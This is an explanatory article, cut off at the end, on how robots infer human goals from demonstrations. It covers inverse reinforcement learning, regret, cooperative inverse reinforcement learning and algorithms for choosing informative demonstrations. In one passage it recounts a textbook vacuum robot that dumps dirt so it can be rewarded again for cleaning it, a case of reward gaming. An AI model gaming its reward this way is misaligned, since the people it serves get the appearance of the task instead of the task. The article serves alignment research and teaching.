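# Teaching a Robot What You Want: How a Teacher Can Choose the Most Informative Examples

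## How does a robot infer a person's goals from examples?

Teaching by demonstration lets a person give a robot a goal without writing it down. The person, called the teacher, carries out a task. The robot, called the learner, watches her, infers her goal, and later acts on that inference. The teacher can simply do the task well, or she can choose examples that make her goal easy to infer. These two approaches often lead to different demonstrations. Researchers have studied what a teacher gains by choosing her examples, how a computer can find the best ones, and whether people choose them unprompted. Most of this work uses the same mathematical model of a task and the same model of the learner.

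### A task as a series of decisions

Suppose a woman carries a full cup of coffee from the kitchen counter to the table, and a pale rug lies between them. If we divide the floor into squares, the square she stands on is the *state*, and the steps she can take are the *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action (she usually lands where she aimed, but sometimes she stumbles). A *reward function* assigns each state a number for how much she wants to be in it. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Together these make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

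Most work on teaching assumes that the reward is linear in a list of measurable features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and the *feature weights* w set how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The coffee example needs two features: whether the square is bare floor and whether it is rug. Suppose the weights are −1 for bare floor and −4 for rug, and there is no discounting. The short route to the table crosses two bare squares and two rug squares, for a total of −10. The route around the rug crosses six bare squares, for a total of −6, so she goes around. A route's total depends only on its *feature counts*, which are (2, 2) for the short route and (6, 0) for the route around the rug.

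*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) points out that the features themselves can be nonlinear functions of the situation, so a linear reward function is less restrictive than it seems. For example, "on the rug with a full cup" can be a single feature. But the learner cannot put a weight on anything missing from the list of features.

Copying a teacher's steps stops working once someone moves the table, but a robot that has learned her reward can compute a new policy for the new room. For this reason, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes the reward function as generally the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task. The robot has to learn the reward from examples because the teacher often can't specify its weights herself. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*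 (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, in which people trade off many things at once and would struggle to say how much each one matters. People also misstate what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again repeatedly. The paper also cautions that the robot should serve the person's goal rather than adopt it as its own. A robot that sees a woman fetch coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

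### From behaviour back to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms for it.

The learner needs some assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. If it assumed that she never errs, a single misstep could rule out her true reward. The usual choice is a *noisily rational* demonstrator, also called a Boltzmann model, who takes better actions more often but not always:

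P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Bayes' rule then turns the model round. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate w, multiplies it by the probability that a person with those weights would have produced the demonstration ζ, and rescales so that the results sum to one:

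P(w | ζ) = P(ζ | w) P(w) / Σ_w′ P(ζ | w′) P(w′)

The learner has three candidate reward functions for the coffee carrier. All three assign −1 to bare floor, but they assign −1, −4 and −100 to rug. The first means she does not care about the rug. In this example, the candidates have equal priors, β = 1, and the trip is a single choice between the two routes. The learner sees her go around the rug.

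| Weight on rug | Probability that she goes round | Learner's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| −100 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

After one trip, the robot can almost rule out the possibility that she doesn't care about the rug, but it has almost no evidence about whether her concern is mild or extreme.

The noise can be modeled in more than one way, and the choice affects what the learner concludes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole routes, so that a route's probability depends only on its total reward. Their example has three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Applying the rule to whole routes gives each a probability of one third, while applying it to each action gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each,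 a difference that doesn't reflect what the driver wants.

They then fitted the route version to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's predicted route matched the driver's real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 77% for the action-by-action model and 72% for predicting the fastest route. The margin over the action-by-action model is small, but the test shows that noisy rationality can describe real people at work. These drivers, however, were not trying to teach a learner. A successor of the method was still the most popular form of IRL when Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

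### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The trouble with −4 and −100 is general. Ng and Russell named it *degeneracy*: for any observed policy there is a large set of rewards under which that policy is optimal. They also worked out what the set looks like. In the linear case, as Brown and Niekum restate the result, each action a that an optimal demonstrator takes in state s, set against each alternative b, yields one inequality:

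w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the vector of discounted feature counts she can expect after taking a and then following her policy. Each inequality cuts the space of weights in half and throws one half away. The weights that survive every cut form the *feasible region*. In the coffee example the way round has counts (6, 0) and the short way (2, 2), so the inequality is 4w_bare − 2w_rug ≥ 0. With bare floor fixed at −1, every rug weight of −2 or below survives.

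Her route also doesn't determine the scale of the weights, since multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which route is best. The region always includes the all-zero reward, under which nothing matters to her and every route is equally good, including the one she took. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers those under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. This selects one reward but provides no evidence that it is hers.

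Nor does noise in her behaviour cure the problem, even for a learner that knows exactly how often she takes each action. For the standard noisy model, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a known formula for every reward that produces a given policy π:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

The function ν can be any function that is zero at the final step. Along any route, the value of ν at each state is added once and subtracted once, except at the starting state. That remaining value is the same for every route from that state, so ν cannot affect which route she prefers.

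### Regret

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A robot that has every weight right except for a common factor of ten will behave perfectly. So researchers mostly grade a learner by *regret*: the reward lost by acting on the inferred goal instead of the true one, counted by the teacher's own reward function. For linear rewards it is

regret = w*·(μ* − μ̂)

where w* holds the true weights, μ* the expected feature counts of the best policy for w*, and μ̂ those of the policy that the robot in fact follows.

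In a second room, the way round takes twelve bare squares and the short way is the same as before. If the true rug weight is −4, the woman would cross the rug, because that route totals −10 and the way round totals −12. A robot that had settled on −100 would go round, and its regret would be 2. If the true weight is −100 and the robot guesses −4, it crosses the rug for a total of −202 instead of −12, and its regret is 190. The robot's guess is off by the same amount in both cases, but the regret is 95 times larger in the second.

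Ramachandran and Amir proved that when a robot is still unsure about the reward, the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one that is optimal for the *mean* of its beliefs about the reward. With the beliefs in the table, the mean rug weight is about −50, so the robot goes around the rug in the second room. This caution is sensible, but if the true weight is −4, the detour is slightly wasteful every morning.

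The second room could instead be used to teach the robot. If the robot watches her cross the rug there, it learns that the rug weight is no lower than −5. The first demonstration showed that the weight is no higher than −2, so the two together leave a narrow range that contains the true value. More demonstrations of the first trip would not have narrowed the range. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved more generally that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour in one environment does not identify the reward. For noisy demonstrators, observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, can resolve the ambiguity. How much the robot learns therefore depends on who chooses the situations and for what purpose.

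### The demonstrator whom nobody watches

So far, the woman has only been carrying coffee. Ramachandran and Amir assume that such a demonstrator is trying to collect as much reward as she can and that her policy is stationary, meaning that what she does in a given state never depends on what she did before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the assumption of *demonstration by expert*, under which the person acts optimally "in isolation", as if there were no robot.

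A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has good reason not to do a task in the most efficient way, because what the robot learns today determines how it will carry her coffee tomorrow. Suppose today's direct route to the table goes nowhere near the rug. If she walks straight there, the robot learns nothing about rugs. She could instead walk up to the edge of the rug and conspicuously go around it. This is a slightly worse way to carry today's coffee, but it may be worth the few extra steps for the sake of all the robot's later trips.

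*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a kitchen example of the same thing. Someone cooking chicken for dinner works quickly and keeps the raw meat away from other food, but someone teaching a complete novice washes her hands at length, in full view, so the novice understands that something about raw chicken is dangerous.

Teaching also breaks the assumption of stationarity. The learner described above treats each action as separate evidence from one fixed policy, but a teacher who has taught the robot about the rug moves on to something else, so her next example depends on the earlier ones. A *literal learner*, which reads every demonstration as plain performance, therefore has a wrong model of its teacher. This may not hurt its learning, since a deliberately clear example can be easy to interpret even for a learner that does not know it is deliberate.

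### Two older lines of work

Computer scientists and psychologists had both studied the choice of examples well before anyone applied it to robots and rewards.

The computer scientists began with simple yes-or-no rules. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which appeared as a journal article in 1995, asked how few labelled examples a helpful teacher needs in order to leave only one rule standing. They called a set of examples that does so a teaching sequence, and defined the *teaching dimension* of a class of rules C as the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the hardest rule in it:

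TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (min over teaching sequences τ for c of |τ|)

To stop teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code, they required the examples to work on *any* learner whose answer fits what it has seen. (Shinohara and Miyano arrived at much the same framework independently.)

How hard a goal is to teach depends on which other goals the learner thinks are possible. One of their constructions, restated with a dishwasher, shows this. There are twenty dishes and twenty-one possible rules: "everything may go in" and, for each dish, "everything except this one". To teach "everything except the copper pan", the teacher only has to hold up the copper pan and say no. To teach "everything may go in", she has to go through all twenty dishes, because each yes eliminates only one other rule. If "everything may go in" is removed from the list, the teaching dimension drops from twenty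 to one.

Most classes are easier to teach than this. For rules that require r particular features out of n to be present, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives Goldman and Kearns's figure as min(r + 2, n + 1) examples, so a rule that uses three features out of a hundred takes five. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, Zhu (2012) compares teaching with other ways of learning, for a learner that has to find a cut-off point on a line. With n random examples, the learner's error shrinks roughly as 1/n. If it chooses its own questions, the error halves with each one. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just to either side of it. This line of work, later named *machine teaching*, computes the smallest or least demanding set of examples that brings a given learner to a given target.

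In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, the psychologists Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modelled how people teach and learn. Their model teacher picks the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner assumes the teacher does so. The model fitted people's behaviour well in three experiments, on concepts defined by rules, prototypes and causal structure. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only even numbers, and a random draw with replacement would produce either with the same probability. Yet nobody trying to help would choose the first, since a novice would conclude that "even" means "two".

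Goldman and Kearns's teacher has to succeed with every consistent learner, whereas the teacher in the psychologists' model predicts the inferences of one particular learner, who in turn reasons about her choices. Researchers applied both ideas to reward learning in the 2010s. In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes applied algorithmic teaching to sequential tasks, with a learner that uses IRL. In 2016, Ho and colleagues combined the Bayesian account of pedagogy with IRL by treating a demonstration as an act of communication. The same year, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the human and robot as partners in a game in which both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

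## Why is the best performance often not the best lesson?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this shared-reward game *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Formally, it is the list

⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The states S, the transition function T and the discount factor γ are defined as in a Markov decision process, except that the next state depends on both players' actions. A_H and A_R are the actions available to the human and the robot. Θ is the set of things the human might want, and θ is the one she wants. When the reward is linear, θ is her list of feature weights. R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward, and P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ.

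The game starts with a random draw of a state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which describes what she wants, but both players know P₀, so the robot starts with the correct probabilities for what she might want. In every round, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The human gets no direct reward for teaching, but her total reward includes the reward from everything the robot does later, so she gains when her actions leave the robot better informed. The robot can get little reward until it learns what she wants. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe this as an indirect incentive for the human to signal the reward and for the robot to learn it from her behaviour.

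An earlier model of assistance, by Fern and colleagues, treated the human as part of the robot's environment. Her behaviour is fixed in advance in that model, so she has no reason to teach. CIRL also differs from the machine teaching of Goldman and Kearns, where the only goal is for the learner to succeed. In CIRL the teacher wants reward, so she stops teaching when a lesson would lose more reward than it gains.

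### From two players to one

The best pair of policies can be hard to find because each player's best choice depends on the other's. In general, when cooperating agents have private information, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the problem's size. CIRL is easier because only the human has private information, and that information is a single fact, θ, that never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees the states and the actions but not θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human takes the action the rule assigns to her own θ. The coordinator then uses Bayes' rule to work out which values of θ could have led to that action.

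A decision-maker who can't see the whole state must act on beliefs about it. This problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), and there are well-known algorithms for solving it. Here each state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| states.

The coordinator knows exactly what the robot knows, so they have the same belief about θ. There is therefore always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief, which statisticians would call a *sufficient statistic*. A teacher can plan her next example from what the robot believes now, without considering how it came to believe it.

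With three human actions and eleven possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹¹ = 177,147 rules to choose from for a single round. Malik and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to compute optimal solutions exponentially faster, but the games that could be solved were still small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on such games, now often called assistance games, used around ten or fewer reward parameters.

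The optimal pair also relies on the human and robot being able to agree on their policies before she learns θ. Real partners have to reach the optimal pair another way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient algorithms for doing so over repeated play.

### Paperclips and staples

To study teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into a learning phase, in which the human can demonstrate, and a deployment phase, in which the robot works alone. Their smallest example has one action in each phase. The human wants office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much she prefers paperclips to staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth

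θp + (1 − θ)q

She can make two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every value of θ equally likely.

The robot's turn is easier to analyse. The robot gets no more evidence in the deployment phase of any such game, so Ramachandran and Amir's result about the mean reward applies. Here the expected value of a batch of p paperclips and q staples is E[θ]p + (1 − E[θ])q, which depends on the robot's belief only through its mean. So 90 staples are best if the mean is below 4/9, 50 of each if it is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 paperclips if it is higher. During teaching, the mean isn't enough, because an action that has a low expected reward may be worth taking for what it reveals.

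Under the demonstration-by-expert assumption, an expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. A literal robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so the expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.02 on her own batch, but the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The table gives the total value of both batches when the robot is a literal learner.

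| She makes | The robot then makes | Value of both batches | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92. It is at least as good as making two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92. So her best policy is to make one of each when θ is in [41/92, 51/92], roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

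She no longer acts as the expert the robot assumes she is, so its replies might no longer be the best ones. If the robot knew her new policy and saw her make two staples, it would infer that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples would still be best. If it saw her make one of each, it would infer that θ is in the middle interval, with a mean of 0.5, and making 50 of each would still be best. By symmetry, 90 paperclips would still be the best reply to two paperclips. Neither player can now gain by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

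The size of the interval depends on how much the robot will do afterwards. If the robot could make only 9 of one kind or 5 of each, the interval would shrink to [5/11, 6/11]. If the human cared only about what the robot makes, as in Milli and Dragan's version of the game for learning from demonstrations, the interval would widen to [4/9, 5/9]. For a θ of 0.445, which is inside the wider interval but outside the original, she would get slightly more from the robot by teaching, but not enough to make up for what she loses on the items she makes herself.

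Averaged over all values of θ, teaching gains very little here. The two batches are worth 69 on average with an expert and a literal robot, and about 69.27 with the better policy. A robot that could read θ directly would raise the average to only 69.28, so teaching achieves nearly all of the possible gain. The example proves that teaching can beat performing, but it doesn't show how large the advantage usually is.

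### When the expert's choice is not the best reply

The theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw from this example uses the idea of a *best response*, the policy that earns the most when the other player's policy is fixed. Write π_E for the expert's policy and br for "best response to". The literal robot plays br(π_E): it runs IRL on what it sees and then acts on the mean. The theorem is that, in some games,

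br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E

A person who understands how the robot learns has a reason to stop behaving as the robot assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to sacrifice some reward in their demonstrations so that the robot learns quickly.

NIPS (2016), the conference where the paper appeared, put reviews of the submitted version online. One reviewer called the proof of this theorem mathematically unsound, but the claim needs only one working example, and anyone can check the arithmetic above by hand. Another reviewer asked whether the result depends on giving the human and the robot different actions. In the office example, it does. If the robot could also make only two items, the mixed choice would bring in 2 in total, and the expert's choice would bring in 4(1 − θ) or 4θ, whichever is larger, which is never less than 2. The expert would then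 already be giving the best lesson. The mixed choice is worth teaching because the robot makes 100 items that way instead of 90, while the human makes two either way.

The best performance can differ from the best lesson even when the teacher and the robot have the same kind of body. In the coffee example, the woman walks to the edge of the rug because today's route doesn't pass it but tomorrow's might. The mismatch there is between the situation she teaches in and the ones the robot will work in.

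The theorem applies only to some games, and even in the office example, the expert's choice is also the best lesson for about 89% of the possible values of θ. Sometimes several actions work equally well and one is clearer, so a person can teach without performing any worse. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a case in which a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one more to place. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human with the second goal does equally well whichever she places first, but placing the top block first shows the robot that she doesn't have the first goal.

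The human with the first goal is in a worse position. Her only good move is to place a block at the side, but half the time a person with the second goal would have done the same. If the robot gave her true goal a probability b beforehand, then even if it assumes that she never errs, its belief afterwards is

2b / (1 + b)

This stays below one half whenever b was below one third. From b = 0.2, the robot's belief in the right goal rises only to 1/3, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she places her own block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and builds the same wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling* and show that, in general, a literal robot can't become certain of a goal from an action that is also optimal for a rival goal. No choice of examples helps here, because she has no move that a literal robot would read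 correctly. They remove the ceiling by making the robot expect her to be signalling.

### A rule for instructive routes

We can try every policy in the office but not in a room full of squares, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a shortcut for teaching a literal learner when the reward is linear. A linear reward depends only on feature counts, so a literal learner can do as well as its demonstrator by matching the counts it saw. The teacher should therefore give a demonstration with the feature counts it wants the learner to reproduce.

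The rule has two steps. The teacher first computes μ_w, the feature counts that the learner would expect to see, on average, from someone with her true weights w. She then chooses the route ζ with feature counts μ(ζ) that maximises

w·μ(ζ) − η‖μ_w − μ(ζ)‖²

The first term is the reward she collects. The second is a penalty for showing the wrong counts, weighted by η. When η is zero, she performs like an expert, and as η grows, she gives up more reward to make the counts representative. Regret would be a better measure of the mismatch, but it takes much longer to compute, so the penalty uses squared distance instead.

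Suppose a floor has two good spots, A and B, where each step at A is worth 1 and each step at B is worth 0.8. An expert walks to A and stays there for eight steps, so her counts are (8, 0) and her reward is 8. Another route spends four steps at A and three at B, so its counts are (4, 3) and its reward is 6.4. If the learner would expect counts of (5, 3) from a noisy person with these weights, the squared distance from those counts is 18 for the expert's route and 1 for the other. With η = 0.2, the expert's route scores 8 − 0.2 × 18 = 4.4 and the other scores 6.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 6.2, so the teacher visits both spots. She would choose the expert's route only if η were below about 0.094.

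The expert's route misleads the learner because it gives no evidence that B is valuable. The learner assumes people are a little erratic, so when it sees someone spend every available step at A, it infers that the rest of the floor is worth much less.

### Expert and instructive routes on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in simulation, on a grid. For the first half of the game, the teacher steers the robot, starting from the middle of the map. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. Each feature is strongest at one point and fades with distance. The robot knows where these points are but has to learn the features' weights, which are each drawn at random between −1 and 1. It learns them with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

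The researchers drew 500 sets of weights for three features and 500 for ten, and gave the learner an expert demonstration and an instructive one for each set. In the illustrated example, the expert goes to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The instructive demonstration visits both good areas.

They measured the robot's regret, the squared error in its inferred reward, and the KL divergence between the distributions of routes that a noisy person would take under the inferred weights and under the true ones. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lower is better for all three.

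| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, the instructive route removes nearly all of the regret. With ten, it removes almost three quarters, even though the inferred reward is nearly as far from the true one as before. The robot can't determine ten weights from one short route, but it can learn the differences that matter most for where it should go.

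These effects are large, but part of them may come from the set-up. The learner's model is of a noisy demonstrator, while the simulated expert makes no mistakes, so the expert doesn't quite fit the model either. All three measures also cover only what the robot learned and leave out the reward the teacher gave up during the demonstration, which CIRL would subtract.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied β, the parameter in the noisy model that sets how rational the robot assumes its teacher to be. The instructive teacher's regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The robot learns nothing from any route if it expects random behaviour. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts the same route for many different weights, so the teacher can't show it which weights are hers.

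A teacher can convey more when the robot assumes some noise in her choices, even if she never errs herself. In the coffee carrier's case, the rug weight might be −4 or −100, and the robot estimates how likely she is to go round the rug under each. At β = 0, both probabilities are 0.5. At β = 1 they are 0.98 and 1.00, and with a perfect demonstrator both are exactly 1. At β = 0.1, however, they are 0.60 and 1.00, so the robot can learn from how often she goes round whether she minds the rug a little or a lot.

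### The simulated teacher

The teacher in the grid experiment was a program that had the true weights, the features and the learner's algorithm, and could compute what the learner would infer. Cross-validation had set its η beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how much better a well-informed teacher could do than an expert when teaching this learner. It can't show that a person would find routes like the program's, or that the routes a person considers instructive would help the robot. One of the NIPS reviewers complained that without real data the experiment couldn't establish that the model is useful in practice.

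People might do better to just perform the task than to try to teach it optimally. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa and colleagues, 2018) points out that a near-optimal demonstration may be easier for a person to give than an optimal lesson, particularly on more complicated robots. To teach optimally, a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and the rule above does not account for that effort.

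The program also started with a known goal, whereas *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who is still learning what she likes by trying several options. The robot sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them. Here too, the person who does best alone doesn't necessarily do best with help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one is not the most efficient chooser, but the robot can infer from her choices how each trial went. Chan and colleagues supported their analysis with small proof-of-concept experiments.

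Finally, the program gave a single demonstration from a fixed starting point. Another reviewer asked whether that alone could explain its advantage, and it could well explain some of it. An expert who started next to the second-best spot might stay there. A robot that had watched her from both starting points would then know about both spots, even though she never took a worse route than she needed to.

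## How can the most informative demonstrations be computed?

A teacher who can choose where each demonstration starts doesn't have to take worse routes to be informative. She can take the best route every time and put her effort into picking the starting points. A computer can pick them for her by solving a machine teaching problem, which Brown and Niekum state as finding the smallest set of demonstrations D for which

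w*·(μ* − μ̂) ≤ ε

The left side is the regret of a robot that runs IRL on D and then plans with the inferred weights. ε is the largest regret the teacher will accept. Checking every possible set is infeasible, since a 9×9 grid with one possible example per square gives 2⁸¹ sets, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and the teacher would have to run IRL on each. Practical algorithms instead compute which weights each demonstration would rule out.

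### What one action rules out

When a learner assumes that its teacher never errs, each action a that she takes in a state s gives it Ng and Russell's inequality

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every alternative b. With four actions per state, a single step yields three of these inequalities, and a ten-step route yields thirty. Each one is a *half-space constraint*, whose boundary is a flat surface through the origin (a line for two features, a plane for three). The feasible region is therefore a cone with its tip at the all-zero reward.

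If the teacher showed every optimal action in every state, the remaining weights would be exactly those under which her policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum call this set the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*. More demonstrations of the policy can't shrink the feasible region any further, because every weight vector in the class is consistent with everything she does. In this one environment, a robot that plans with any weights from inside the class will behave as well as one that knows the true weights, so the teacher only needs to narrow the feasible region to the class.

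Two actions tie on an edge of the class, so her policy is still optimal there, but another policy is too, and the robot might follow that one instead.

The same geometry also works when the robot is the teacher. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses behavioural equivalence classes to choose which demonstrations a robot shows to a person who is learning to predict what it will do.

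### Six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate the idea with a grid of two rows and three columns. The task ends in the top left cell. The top middle cell is grey, and all the others are white. The reward has one weight for white cells and one for grey cells, and γ is 0.9. From the top right cell, the optimal policy avoids the grey cell by going down, left along the bottom row and up to the goal.

The way round passes through five white cells, counting the start and the goal. The direct way passes through white, grey and white. Since she prefers the way round,

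(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)w_white ≥ w_white + γw_grey + γ²w_white

which simplifies to

w_grey ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w_white = 2.539w_white

Without discounting, the factor would be 3 instead of 2.539, because the detour replaces one grey cell with three white ones. The other constraint is w_white ≤ 0. If white cells had positive reward, she would wander around on them instead of heading for the goal. These two constraints define the policy's behavioural equivalence class, and every other inequality follows from them. With the white weight fixed at −1, the grey weight can be −2.539 or lower.

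Now suppose she follows the same policy from the bottom right cell, going left twice and then up. In the middle of the bottom row she could have gone up through the grey cell instead, but that way is no shorter, so her choice shows only that w_grey ≤ w_white. However many times she repeats this demonstration, the robot can't rule out that she likes both colours equally. If the true grey weight is −4 and the robot settles on −2, it will cut through the grey cell whenever it starts in the top right, with a regret of about 1.31 each time.

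A single demonstration from the top right cell avoids it. That route makes the decisive choice at its first step and then runs along the bottom row, so it produces both constraints that matter. It leaves the same feasible region as seeing the whole policy would.

### Shrinking the volume

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, gave the first algorithm for finding such starting points. They measure the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the feasible region, which they estimate by sampling. The algorithm works like this:

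1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights.
2. Draw a large number of weight vectors at random from a cube, for example with every weight between −1 and 1.
3. For each possible starting state, follow the optimal policy and count how many of the random vectors satisfy all the constraints from that route and from the routes already chosen.
4. Add the route that leaves the fewest vectors.
5. Repeat until the surviving share falls below a threshold.

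If the policy sometimes has several equally good actions, the algorithm chooses the starting state, samples several routes from it, and keeps the best one.

On the six-cell grid, the route from the bottom right leaves 12.5% of the random vectors and the route from the top right leaves about 4.9%. The algorithm would therefore choose the route from the top right first.

Choosing the best next route each time is a *greedy* strategy, and it doesn't always find the best set. But a demonstration never rules out more weights later in the sequence than it would have earlier, a property called submodularity. For measures with this property, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size achieves. The measure here is the volume removed, so if the best three demonstrations would remove 99% of the cube, three greedy ones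 would remove at least 62.6%. That could still leave more than a third of the cube, though greedy choices usually do much better.

Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on two small maps with three features each. On the first map, the robot has to reach a star by crossing light or dark terrain. When both terrains carry the same penalty, the algorithm chooses one route, starting from the farthest point that has two equally long ways to the star. When dark terrain carries a higher penalty, the starting point moves to where the light way's extra length almost offsets the dark way's extra penalty. The second map has two possible goals, and the algorithm picks starting points near where they are equally attractive. It needs two routes here because a single route could also mean that the teacher wants to avoid the other goal.

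In all these cases, the useful demonstrations start near a decision where the best options are close in value. If one option is far better than the rest, the teacher would choose it under almost any weights, so the robot learns little from her choice. Cakmak and Lopes also gave human teachers written advice based on this principle.

An IRL learner was given either the chosen routes or optimal routes from random starting points. To reach similar performance, it needed about 16 times as many random routes as chosen ones on the first map and about 8 times as many on the second. These differences are large, but the maps were designed by hand so that a few starting points mattered much more than the others.

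### Why volume can mislead

The first problem is choosing the threshold in the last step. On the six-cell grid, no set of demonstrations can reduce the surviving share below about 4.9%, so with a threshold of 4% the algorithm would never stop. If the threshold is too high, the algorithm stops while the robot can still make serious mistakes. The right value is different for every task and can't be determined from volume, since even a thin region can contain rewards that lead to very different behaviour.

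Ties are more serious. Suppose the floor has wood, tile and rug, and the woman can reach the table equally well by a wooden route or a tiled one. She demonstrates both. The first demonstration tells the robot that wood is at least as good as tile, and the second that tile is at least as good as wood. Writing d for the difference in feature counts, the robot now has

w·d ≥ 0 and −w·d ≥ 0

so w·d = 0. Only the weights on a plane survive. A plane has no volume, so the algorithm reports that no uncertainty is left and stops, even if the robot hasn't learned anything about the rug. (If the tied routes have identical feature counts, d is zero and both inequalities are harmless.) Brown and Niekum give an example in which the algorithm stops in just this way, before the teacher has shown what to do from the top right corner of the map. Worse, the algorithm actively seeks out such ties, because showing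 the second of two tied actions appears to remove all the remaining volume at once.

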